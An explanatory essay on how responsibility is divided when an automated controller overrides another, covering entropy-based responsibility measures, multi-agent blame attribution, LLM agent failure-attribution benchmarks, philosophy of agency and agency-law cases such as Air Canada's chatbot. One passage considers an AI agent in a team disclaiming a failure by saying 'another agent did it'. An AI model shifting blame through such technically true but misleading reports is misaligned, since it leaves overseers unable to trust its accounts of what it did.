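When a person acts on a machine's advice, it may be more useful to ask how much the person generally adds. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that the 1/(*k* + 1) measure is deterministic and looks back at one known event. System designers need to know what a person will contribute on average. If *Y* is the machine's classification and *X* is the action the person selects, which the system then carries out, Douer and Meyer define the person's share as

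Resp = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*).

*H*(*X*) is the entropy of the action, −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*), which measures in bits how uncertain the action is. *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the machine advised. The share is 0 if the advice fully determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of the advice.

Suppose an alarm advises stopping half the time, and the operator follows its advice, whichever it is, nine times out of ten. The operator also stops half the time, so *H*(*X*) = 1 bit. Given the advice, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the operator's share is 47%. An operator who follows the advice 99 times out of 100 has a share of 8%. The share is the same whether the operator departs from the advice by pressing the wrong button at random or by acting on better information.

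Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a simplified weapon system that recommends targets to a rational operator. The operator's share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero when the machine is more than three times as good. Even with a much better machine, the share rises to 40–50% if the operator weighs the consequences of mistakes very differently from the designers. In this model, the share is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or can only veto it. But the model leaves out time pressure, which could matter a great deal to an operator with only a few seconds to use a veto.

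Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, calculated how much an operator in an Israeli dairy contributed to the outcome. When a sensor reports that a milk container is empty, the operator starts a wash. About one alert in 4,000 is false, and washing a full container ruins the milk, which costs an average of 5,040 shekels. Checking the container costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alert was right. Even when the operator suspects that the container is full, the alert is right 99.8% of the time, so complying has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for checking. The best policy is therefore always to comply, which makes the operator's calculated contribution zero. Yet when the researchers described a case in which an operator had complied with a false alert, the shift supervisor held the operator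 fully responsible, and three other people who did not do the operator's job gave similar answers.

This is weak evidence about how people judge, because only one person was questioned in each job. The example is more useful for showing that the two measures can disagree completely. Refusing to start that wash would have saved the milk, so the operator's action scores 1 by Chockler and Halpern's measure. The other measure's zero describes a policy over thousands of alerts. An operator can fairly cite it to show that complying was reasonable, but not to show that pressing the button had no effect.

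### Controllers that react to each other

Controllers often choose their actions in response to one another, as a safety process does when it watches a planner. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) study teams that act over many steps. They define a team's loss as the gap between its best possible performance and its actual performance, and compare ways of dividing the blame for that loss. Ideally, the blame would add up to the whole loss, agents that contribute equally would receive equal blame, and agents that contribute nothing would receive none. An agent would also never receive more blame for behaving better while the others stayed the same. The researchers prove that no method can satisfy all four requirements.

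In one simulation, two agents control the same figure on a grid. The first chooses the figure's moves, and the second can replace a move with a better one, but each replacement incurs a penalty. The second agent decides when to intervene by predicting the first agent's mistakes. A method that rewards good behaviour should assign the second agent the least blame when its predictions are accurate, but the Shapley value does not. A firm whose override system was assessed by Shapley value could therefore have a reason to make the system's predictions less accurate.

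Blaming each agent for the improvement it could have made alone avoids this problem but has the same weakness as the but-for test. In a simulation where at least two of four agents had to change their actions together, this method assigned no blame. The researchers propose a compromise called average participation, which keeps a weaker form of the incentive and never assigns more blame than the total loss, but often assigns much less. They also suggest that uncertainty about how an agent behaves should never increase its blame. This rule would protect a planner's owner if the planner's proposed commands were missing from the log, but it would also reward an owner who chose not to record them.

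The 2022 paper on actual causality shows that the degree of responsibility can also reward bad dispositions. An assassin poisons a victim's water at the first of two opportunities. He scores 1 if he would never have tried again, but only 1/2 if he would have used the second opportunity after missing the first, because preventing the death then means changing two of his actions. A planner that would have sped up again after slowing down could halve its score in the same way. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a measure that ignores the agent's own further misdeeds when counting the necessary changes, so the assassin scores 1 in both cases.

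Triantafyllou and colleagues also object to holding one agent's reaction fixed while changing the action it reacted to. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. Under Halpern's later version of the definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because an antidote in the wine would have worked if the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have seen the antidote go into the wine and poisoned the water instead. Under their definition, the test is therefore whether each agent would still have had the same information when it acted. In simulations of a card game, correcting for this and a related problem changed the agents' scores by a total of up to 50–112%, depending on the method.

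In the robot's accident, the safety process may have swerved because the robot was going too fast, in which case part of the speed's effect passed through the swerve. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) gives a way to separate the part of an action's effect that passes through later agents' actions from the rest. The planner's owner would want a large part of the effect to have passed through the safety process, but that would also show that the planner had provoked the swerve.

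### Tracing failures in teams of language-model agents

These methods mostly assume that someone can write down the equations. Nobody can do this for a team of AI agents that browse the web, read files and pass messages to one another, so researchers have tried having a language model read the log and identify the agent that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called Who&When, which contains 184 labelled failures from 127 agent systems. An algorithm generated most of these systems, but one, Magentic-One, was carefully built by hand. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total deciding which agent was responsible for each failure and at which step, and they were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

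The researchers tested three methods with GPT-4o. In one, the model reads the whole log at once. In another, it reads one step at a time until it finds a mistake, and in the third it repeatedly picks the half of the log that contains the mistake. The table averages the results over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
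|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guessing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The method that was best at identifying the agent did worse than guessing at identifying the step, and no method beat guessing by much at identifying steps. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy was close to zero. The methods did better in aggregate, and all three correctly identified the agent that most often caused Magentic-One's failures. That helps a developer decide which agent to fix, but it is weak evidence about which agent caused a particular failure.

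GPT-4o is now an old model, and papers on newer methods report better results. *StepFinder* (2026) reports that it significantly outperforms earlier language-model methods on Who&When at lower cost. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compares, on both parts of the benchmark, but finds that every method is still much worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent. In tests with a small model, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that many predictions on the Magentic-One logs were more than 30 steps from the labelled mistake.

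Agent accuracy can also make a method look better than it is. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in one log, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. Another risk is that some benchmark files reveal where their builders inserted an error. *BLADE* (2026) removes this information before testing, and scores from studies that left it in would be less trustworthy.

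The Who&When labels also have a problem. Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as one whose correction would turn failure into success. This resembles the but-for test, but their definition also assumes that the later steps are corrected, and it selects the earliest error if several are decisive. Taken literally, it always selects the first mistake, because correcting that mistake also corrects everything after it. In the robot's accident, it would select the planner's speed and ignore the swerve, although each was decisive. In practice, the experts looked for the most serious mistake, and they admit that this was sometimes subjective.

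They also worked from logs, without rerunning the systems to see whether a correction would have helped. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states the remedy in its title. A single rerun would prove little, though, because language-model agents can act differently each time. Suppose the team succeeds in 70% of reruns with the step corrected and 40% without the correction. That would mean the mistake raised the chance of failure from 30% to 60%. This is good evidence that the mistake mattered, but the agent's owner could still say that this particular run might have failed even with the step corrected.

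## Deciding whether the overridden agent owns the act

A party can contribute to an accident without the accident, or any part of it, being that party's act. The pedestrian's position in the passage was as necessary to the robot's collision as the planner's speed, but nobody would call the collision the pedestrian's act.

Philosophers have proposed several tests of when an act is a person's own. These tests apply directly to a driver or pilot whom an automatic system has overridden. For a program such as the planner, they can at most show where an act came from, unless programs can bear moral responsibility. Porter and colleagues deny that programs can.

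### Whether the agent was conscious of the act

John Locke's *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, ties responsibility to consciousness. Locke calls "person" a forensic term because we use it to assign actions and their merit, and he holds that people own only the actions their consciousness extends to. He imagines two consciousnesses that share one body but cannot communicate, one acting by day and the other by night. He concludes that the day-man and the night-man are as distinct as Socrates and Plato. Punishing someone for an act he was never conscious of would be like punishing him for what his twin did because the two look alike. Locke adds that the law does not punish a sober man for what he did while mad. Courts have since faced a similar problem with defendants who have divided personalities.

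The robot's controllers somewhat resemble the day-man and the night-man, since they take turns driving the same wheels and the planner may have no information about what happened while it was overridden. But Locke's case depends on the two being unable to communicate. Engineers could let the planner read the safety process's log, and it would be strange if this access made the planner the owner of the swerve. It would know about the swerve only as a man might know about his twin's crime from reading a newspaper. Locke also restricts persons to beings capable of happiness and misery, and nobody has shown that a route planner is capable of either.

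Memory is also a poor basis for attributing actions to machines because their owners can delete it. Locke holds that an action beyond the reach of someone's consciousness concerns them no more than if it had never happened. If that applied to the planner, its owner could clear it of speeding by deleting two seconds of its memory.

Locke accepts that courts punish a man for what he did while drunk, even if he remembers nothing, but only because they cannot tell a real loss of consciousness from a pretended one. The prosecution can prove the act, but the "want of consciousness cannot be proved for him". God, Locke thinks, will judge people only for what they were conscious of. On this view, a defendant who could prove unconsciousness would deserve to go free. Logs can sometimes supply that proof when a machine or its driver honestly disclaims an act, provided the party making the disclaimer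 could not have edited them.

Most people would instead say the drunkard is guilty because he chose to drink. Locke's explanation also covers sleepwalkers, whom he thinks human courts may punish even though they made no such choice.

### An override that never acts

"I could not have stopped it" sounds like an excuse because many people believe that someone is responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) calls this the principle of alternate possibilities and argues that it is false.

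In Frankfurt's best-known example, a man called Black wants Jones to do something. Black watches Jones and will intervene only if he sees a sign, perhaps a twitch in Jones's face, that Jones is about to decide otherwise. He could then use a threat, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt considers him just as responsible as if Black had not been there, because Black's readiness to intervene had no effect on what Jones did.

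Suppose the delivery robot also had a scheduling process that would have raised its speed to 1.5 metres per second if the planner had chosen anything lower. The planner chooses 1.5, so the scheduler does nothing. The planner's choice fails the but-for test because the robot would have travelled at that speed either way. Frankfurt's reasoning still attributes the speed to the planner, so the planner's owner cannot use the scheduler as an excuse. A party that blames an override therefore needs evidence that the override intervened.

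Another of Frankfurt's cases supports the defense of an agent that really was overridden. Jones has decided to do something when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. He panics, forgets his decision and acts purely out of fear. Frankfurt says that Jones may be fully responsible for the decision but hardly for the act, because the decision played no part in producing it. The planner in the previous section's hypothetical is in a similar position. It had scheduled a swerve for 2.1 seconds, but the safety process swerved first. The planner's schedule is evidence of a bad design, but the swerve that hit the pedestrian came from the safety process.

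Philosophers still dispute whether Frankfurt refuted the principle. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, a set of course notes, describes the "flicker of freedom" reply that Jones still has an alternative, because Black has to wait for a sign from him and whether to give it is up to Jones. That alternative may be too slight to make anyone responsible. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* suggests that the motive may be part of what defines an act. If so, the act Jones does for his own reasons is different from the one he would have done under Black's control, and he could have avoided the act he did.

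Others question how much the example proves. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that people who start from the common-sense principle should not give it up because of such stories. It argues from a compatibilist position, which here means that people can be responsible even if prior causes determine everything they do. Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, argues that opponents of compatibilism can accept Frankfurt's point and still reject compatibilism.

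The dispute matters less for disclaimers than for free will. Defenders of the principle mostly argue that Jones kept some alternative, and few want to excuse him. An investigator can also look for the thin alternative in a machine. If the planner had proposed 1.0, a log of proposed commands would show the proposal and the scheduler's correction.

### Whether the act came from the agent's own reasoning

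John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use a driving-school car with dual controls to distinguish two kinds of control. A learner steers right. Her instructor also wants to go right, and would use his own controls if she steered any other way. She lacks *regulative control*, the power to make the car do something else. But the car turns right because she decides to and steers it, so she has *guidance control*. If the instructor takes over the steering, she has neither. In the doctoral thesis *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) accepts that guidance control can make someone responsible without regulative control.

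*Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes two conditions for guidance control. The process that leads to the act must be moderately responsive to reasons, and it must be the agent's own. A process is responsive if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, it would lead the agent to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street needing help may recognise the reason to go out and still be unable to, so the process that keeps him indoors is not responsive enough.

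Engineers can run a similar test on the planner by replaying its approach to the passage with the speed limit clearly marked in the map, or with children ahead, and checking whether it slows down. If it usually does, its choice of speed came from a process that responds to relevant considerations. If it registers the limit but never acts on it, it resembles the agoraphobic. Awkwardly, this means a planner that can't obey speed limits has a better excuse than one that can. But the excuse covers only the planner, and the firm bears more responsibility if it released a planner with that defect.

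Agents make a process their own by taking responsibility for it. They must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may react to them morally for those effects, and they must have appropriate evidence for both beliefs. This condition protects people who have been brainwashed or covertly manipulated, since their decisions may respond well to reasons without being their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to accept the outcome and cannot blame the coin.

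A route planner does not take responsibility in this sense, but the company that operates the robot can. The coin example applies to the company, which chose to let two programs decide how the robot moves. It therefore cannot disown their decisions, even if it could not have predicted them.

After 2.0 seconds the planner had neither kind of control over the wheels, so it can correctly deny that it swerved. Responsibility for the injury is a further question. Porter, drawing on Fischer and Ravizza, holds an agent responsible for a harm only if one could reasonably expect the harm to follow from the act and the harm came about primarily because of it. These conditions are partly meant to protect someone who injures a person by deflecting a danger that a third party created. If the safety process swerved because the planner was going too fast, the supplier of the safety process could claim the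 same protection. The pedestrian's lawyer would answer that braking would have ended the danger without directing it at anyone.

### Tracing the act to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may have too little control at the moment of a crash to be responsible for what she does then. She is still responsible for the crash, because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive and might cause an accident. Following responsibility back to an earlier choice is called tracing. Tracing can also clear the driver if someone else tampered with her brakes or secretly drugged her tea, since that person is then responsible instead.

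The planner chose 1.5 metres per second while it still had control, so there is an earlier choice to trace back to. That choice caused the override if the safety process took over because of the speed. If the process was reacting to a dog that ran into the passage, the choice did not cause the override, but the speed still made the swerve dangerous. Porter would count either connection. On her account, people can be responsible for a loss of control by causing it or by deciding to act even though they will lack control, and the drunk driver does both.

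The remaining fact is what information the planner had. The drunk driver knew the risk, but the planner had no comparable information if its map contained no limit and nothing indicated that the safety process might swerve. The trace then continues to whoever left that information out. Successful tracing connects the collision to the planner's choice of speed, but it doesn't make the swerve the planner's act. The choice to swerve instead of braking still belongs to the safety process and its designers.

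A failure to check a system beforehand can also be the earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss collision-avoidance systems that make an aircraft swerve away from another. Pilots normally defer to the system in a split-second emergency, though they can override it. A pilot may be responsible for a crash if he could have checked whether the system would let him do his duty, failed to, and was later locked into its decisions. But pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and designers are obliged to make such checks possible. Boeing left MCAS out of the 737 MAX manuals, so tracing responsibility back from the Lion Air pilots soon leads to Boeing.

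Porter extends tracing to decisions to delegate. She argues that a harm caused by an autonomous system is attributable to the people who designed, approved and deployed it, even if none of them foresaw the harm. This is her answer to the worry that such machines leave harms for which nobody is responsible. She treats blame as a separate matter. In her view, those people deserve blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if their reason for delegating did not justify imposing that risk.

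### Whether its design excuses a machine

If we can trace responsibility for the swerve back to the speed, we can apparently also trace it further back to the planner's design. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that a machine's design excuses it in the same way that covert manipulation excuses a person.

Suppose someone secretly arranges matters so that a man can choose only among acts that harm a third person. The man can still be responsible, because he may want to do the harmful act he picks. Suppose instead that the manipulator plants beliefs and desires in him so that he cannot conceive of doing anything else. He does what he wants, but the manipulator has determined what he wants, and Courtenage concludes that he is not responsible. A machine is always in the position of the man with implanted desires, because its designers set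 its goals and the values by which it ranks its options.

Companies also have designers, the founders who write their purposes and rules. Courtenage thinks companies can still be responsible, because they are made up of people whose wills the founders did not design and who can revise the company's aims. A machine may have human users and supervisors, but they are not parts of it.

Courtenage argues that building randomness into a machine does not free it from its design, because the designers also decided that it would obey the random result, whereas a person who throws dice has chosen to let them decide. A machine that rewrites its own code is not free of its design either, because it judges the changes by standards that came from that design. He concedes that a very general design might leave a robot enough freedom to be responsible, much as people can be responsible despite the influence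 of their teachers. His example is a robot whose only instructions are to make people happy by being happy itself, and to learn how from people who seem happy. He leaves open how much freedom is enough.

The comparison with manipulation is questionable. A manipulator replaces beliefs and desires that the victim already had, but the planner had no goals until its designers gave it some. Design resembles upbringing in this respect, and we do not normally excuse people because their upbringing gave them their goals. If that is right, ownership of the act depends on how much room a particular design leaves, and Courtenage's concession matters more than his general rule. Porter denies that current systems are moral agents, but thinks future ones that learned genuine regard for others might bear a small share of responsibility alongside the people who deployed them.

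The planner's owner would gain little from the argument anyway. It excuses both controllers equally, so it cannot shift responsibility for the collision from the planner to the safety process. It also depends on the designers having determined what the planner would do, which suggests blaming the designers, just as we blame someone who manipulates another person into causing harm.

### Where the agent ends

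The planner's report treats the safety process as somebody else. That assumes a boundary around the planner, and moving the boundary changes the answer.

| What counts as the agent | Did it choose the speed? | Did it choose the swerve? |
|---|---|---|
| The copy of the planner running in this robot | Yes | No |
| A new copy, if the planner had restarted at 2.5 seconds | No | No |
| The planner program, in every robot that runs it | Yes, through this copy | No |
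| The whole robot | Yes | Yes |

If the boundary were drawn this tightly, the restarted copy could truthfully deny everything, which is a good reason to draw it more loosely. Locke distinguishes the person, who extends only as far as consciousness, from the man, the living human being who stays the same even if he forgets. A restart would break the planner's continuity as something like a Lockean person, but the robot would still be the same one that hit the pedestrian.

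A recall applies to the program because a fault in it will be present in every copy, but the program is a poor unit for deciding who did what on a particular day. Identical copies that share no memory are like Locke's twins, and one did not do what another did. Locke also counts a single consciousness acting by turns in two bodies as one person, and copies that shared a single memory would be closer to that case.

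The choice of where to draw an agent's boundary is more pressing with language models, because the planner and the checker in a team of AI agents may be the same model working under different instructions. If one of them reports that "another agent did it", the claim can be true if "agent" means a running copy but false if it means the model, so anyone assessing the claim has to find out which is meant.

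Drawing the boundary around the whole robot removes the planner's disclaimer, and some philosophers would draw the boundary wider still. Sven Nyholm argues that automated cars and military robots do not act independently but collaborate with the humans who initiate, supervise and manage what they do. On this view the delivery robot acts together with its operating company, which makes it harder for the company to deny its part in the act. But a boundary this wide can hide differences that matter to the parties. The company's staff could hardly have intervened in the 1.1 seconds before the collision, and attributing the act to the whole group would obscure a supplier's design fault.

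Different purposes need different boundaries, but a party should not be free to redraw its own boundary after an accident. If the company promotes the robot as one product and advertises how well it avoids pedestrians, it is using the safety process to sell the robot and counting it as part of the robot. It can hardly treat that process as separate after it makes the robot swerve into someone.

### Tracking and tracing in cars with two modes

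If people and machines form one system, we can ask how well the people control it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt guidance control to address this question and propose two necessary conditions for what they call meaningful human control.

The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If the reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would have to change accordingly. Good results alone do not show that a system meets this condition. One image classifier reliably separated photographs of wolves and huskies, but it was responding to the snow behind most of the wolves and would have misclassified a husky in snow.

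The *tracing* condition is stricter than the ordinary idea of tracing blame to an earlier choice. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be able to see that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) applies these conditions to dual-mode vehicles, which either a person or an automated system can drive. It places human reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. Proximal reasons, such as an intention to brake or steer right, are closest to what the car does. Distal reasons, such as a plan to get home safely, are more general, and society's norms are even more distal.

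In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry crossing its path, and the crash killed the Tesla's driver. The company argued that he had not been monitoring the car properly, despite several warnings to take the wheel. The car tracked his proximal reasons, or immediate intentions, since it would have slowed if he had braked. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not fulfil that intention without him. It did not detect the lorry, and it did not pull over when he was inattentive. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control, if it makes the car respond better to their plans.

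They also describe how tracing can fail in such a car. The manufacturer knows the system's limits but passes responsibility to drivers through the terms and conditions. The driver accepts it but overestimates the car, or their own ability to take back control in time. Nobody then has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that the condition requires.

To show what better tracking might look like, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a simple rule of following a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. They imagine two drivers whose cars obey this rule. Lucy is driving by hand in thick fog when her car takes over and swerves round a wreck she has not seen. John recognises his duty to stop and help but tries to drive past. His car disconnects the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help. Lucy's car overrode her driving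 to carry out her plan to get home safely, while John's overrode both his driving and his plan.

Despite this difference, if the swerve had injured somebody, it would be unfair to say that Lucy had done it merely because she would have approved of swerving. In later work on free will, Frankfurt argued that it matters whether people identify with the desires that move them. An unwilling addict takes the drug because of a craving he wishes he did not have, while a willing addict is glad to have it. By analogy, the swerve might be more Lucy's act than the stop was John's. But even the unwilling addict acts on his own craving, whereas Lucy's car acted on another controller's command.

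In the robot's case, the planner's command to travel at 1.5 metres per second was proximal and the speed limit was distal. A robot built to follow the limit would have entered at 1.0 metres per second, and the swerve would have been harmless. By this standard, tracking failed before the override.

Tracing may have failed as well. Suppose the planner's developers knew that it sometimes exceeded limits, the supplier knew that swerves were dangerous above those limits, and nobody knew both facts. The robot would then not have been under meaningful human control, but someone may still have been at fault, because whoever combined the two programs could have asked.

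The conditions don't settle whose reasons a machine should follow. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that reasonable people will disagree about this, for instance about whether a car should force John to stop. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good conduct either. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack. She is clearly culpable because the weapon is under her control.

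### What an overridden agent may still owe

A driver whose car overrode her and hit a cyclist may be blameless, but it would still be wrong for her to drive away. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander does not feel, and we would think worse of him if he brushed it aside too easily. Williams argued that our relation to what we have done involves more than blame.

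It is less clear how far this extends to someone whose controls had been taken over by another controller. The lorry driver was driving, whereas the overridden driver was closer to a passenger. Still, she chose to take that car on the road, and she is probably the person best placed to stop, call an ambulance and give a full account of what happened. Others may take her distress as an admission of guilt, particularly if she is the only human present, which would make her an obvious "moral crumple zone". Courts and investigators should therefore judge fault separately from what she felt or offered.

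The planner's engineers can build in some of the conduct we would expect of a decent driver, though nobody has reason to think the planner feels regret. After any collision, the planner could keep the robot still, call for help and preserve the logs of both controllers. Its report could state that the safety process had control of the wheels from 2.0 seconds and that the planner had entered the passage at one and a half times the speed limit.

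## Acting through an agent: when one party's act counts as another's

The law often counts one party's act as another's, so the planner's owner can show that the planner did not swerve and still be held responsible for the swerve. Lawyers have an old maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself.

The maxim is not literally true. When a collector sends an agent to an auction, the agent, not the collector, makes the bid. But the bid counts as the collector's if certain conditions hold, and the collector can successfully disclaim it by showing that one of them was not met.

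### Authors, actors and proxies

Thomas Hobbes gave an early account of these conditions in chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651). He calls the person who speaks or acts for somebody else the *actor*, and the person who owns those words and actions the *author*. An actor who makes an agreement within his authority binds the author just as if the author had made it in person, but an actor who only pretends to have authority binds only himself. Anyone who deals with an actor without checking what authority he has does so at their own risk.

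Hobbes adds that a rector, master or overseer can represent an inanimate thing, such as a church, a hospital or a bridge. But a bridge cannot be an author, because it cannot authorise anybody. The overseer's authority to maintain the bridge has to come from the people who own or govern it.

Hobbes's point about authority applies to the delivery robot, although he does not discuss things that act for a person. The planner cannot authorise anything, so it doesn't help the robot's owner to point out that the planner never approved the swerve. Any authority the safety process had to take control of the wheels came from the people who put it in the robot.

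The philosopher Kirk Ludwig explains in "Proxy Agency in Collective Action" (2014) how one person's act can constitute another's. When a company's spokesperson reads out a statement on the right occasion, her reading it is the company's announcement, and the company doesn't have to do anything further. On Ludwig's account, this works because the people concerned accept a rule that gives her a role and treats what she does in that role as the company's act.

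This account suits acts that depend on people recognising them, such as announcing, voting, selling and signing, so a solicitor can sell your house for you. It doesn't cover acts like eating or running into a pedestrian, which happen whatever rules people accept. A contract that a program makes could therefore be its owner's act in Ludwig's sense, but the robot's collision probably could not. If the operating company has to pay for the collision, that must be because of some other rule.

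### The legal routes and what defeats them

Suppose a delivery firm allows its buyer to spend up to £10,000 on a robot, and she orders one for £15,000. Agency law offers the seller several ways to hold the firm to the order.

The first is *actual authority*. An agent has actual authority to do what she reasonably believes her principal wants, based on what the principal has told or shown her. The buyer knows about the limit, so she has no actual authority to place this order. If the firm had told her only to "get a decent robot", she might have had it.

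*Apparent authority* depends on what the seller could reasonably believe. If the firm introduced the buyer as its head of purchasing and has paid for larger orders before, the order can bind the firm even though the firm had forbidden it. But the seller's belief must rest on something the firm said or did. The buyer's own assurance is not enough, and the seller cannot rely on apparent authority if it knew about the limit or should have suspected one.

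The firm can also adopt the order afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. If it finds out what the buyer did and keeps the robot anyway, the law generally treats her as having had authority all along. The firm must know the important facts, so keeping the robot while believing it cost £10,000 does not ratify the higher price. The buyer must also have acted, or claimed to act, on the firm's behalf.

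These rules mostly concern agreements. For injuries, the law usually holds employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their employment. An employer can be liable even if it took every care and had forbidden the act. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver obstructed a rival's bus against his employer's orders, and the employer still had to pay because the driver was doing its business at the time.

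An employer can avoid liability for a worker's act by showing that he was an independent contractor, that he was on loan to another firm that was liable for him, or that he was pursuing his own purposes. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor at Morrisons published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, which he could access only because of his job. The UK Supreme Court still held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company rather than doing its business.

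Criminal law has a separate rule, *innocent agency*, for people who use others as instruments. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium preparation, and told her it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby did not need any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. The nurse's young son later gave the baby a large dose, and the baby died. A jury convicted the mother of murder, and the reviewing judges upheld the conviction. They treated the boy's act as the mother's because he did not understand what he was doing.

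The mother was still guilty even though she had planned for the nurse, not the boy, to give the poison. If the nurse had realised what the bottle contained and given it anyway, the nurse would probably have been the killer and the mother her accomplice. The rule also depends on the mother's intention. If she had honestly mistaken the laudanum for medicine, nobody involved would have had the guilty mind that murder requires.

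### Programs as instruments

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, does not apply the rules for employees to computer programs. It defines agency as a relationship between two persons, in which the agent agrees to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and owes the principal loyalty. Because a program cannot have legal rights and obligations, it is not a person in this sense, and the Restatement classes it as an instrument of whoever uses it. If the program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the user's legal position is the same as with any other faulty instrument.

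This takes a defence away from the program's owner. A principal can sometimes argue that an agent exceeded her authority, but that argument makes little sense for a tool such as a drill. It can also leave an injured person worse off. The victim of a faulty tool may have to prove that its owner was careless or that its maker sold a defective product. The pedestrian would not need to prove either if programs were employees, because an employer pays for an employee's negligence even when the employer was not careless.

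In 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. It attributes an automated system's action by whatever procedure the parties to the contract have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The rule does not require the program to be anyone's agent.

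The model law also bars a party from relying on an action that the other party could not reasonably have expected, if the first party knew or should have known that the other did not expect it. Suppose a seller's system offers a €20,000 robot for €2. The offer is still the seller's, but a buyer who could see that it was a mistake cannot hold the seller to it. This rule is better than letting the seller disown its system, because buyers can still rely on ordinary offers without asking how involved a human was.

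### Air Canada's chatbot and Workday's screening software

The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* also did not rely on agency law. When Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, the airline's chatbot told him that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after flying, but the airline's policy required him to apply beforehand. The tribunal treated the chatbot's answer as the airline's own statement and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate.

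Besides arguing that the chatbot had a separate identity, Air Canada made the better argument that Moffatt could have read the correct policy, since the chatbot had given him a link to it. The tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI defences.

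*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a supplier can be an agent of its customers. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and says it rejected him because of these characteristics. The US discrimination laws he relies on cover employers' agents as well as employers. Workday replied that it only supplies software and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

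In July 2024 a federal judge in California let Mobley's case against Workday continue on the theory that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. She contrasted Workday with a company whose spreadsheet an employer uses to sort candidates. The theory is compatible with the Restatement because the alleged agent is Workday itself, not its program. The judge ruled only that Mobley had alleged enough to proceed, not that Workday was an agent or had discriminated. Evidence that the software only applied criteria each employer chose would help Workday.

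Air Canada used a chatbot and denied responsibility for what it told a passenger, while Workday supplied a system and said responsibility lay with the customers who used it. If Workday's argument worked for every supplier and Air Canada's for every user, the applicant or passenger would have nobody to sue.

### Perplexity's shopping assistant

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI assistant. When a user tells the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. Only the browser, which runs on the user's computer, communicates with Amazon.

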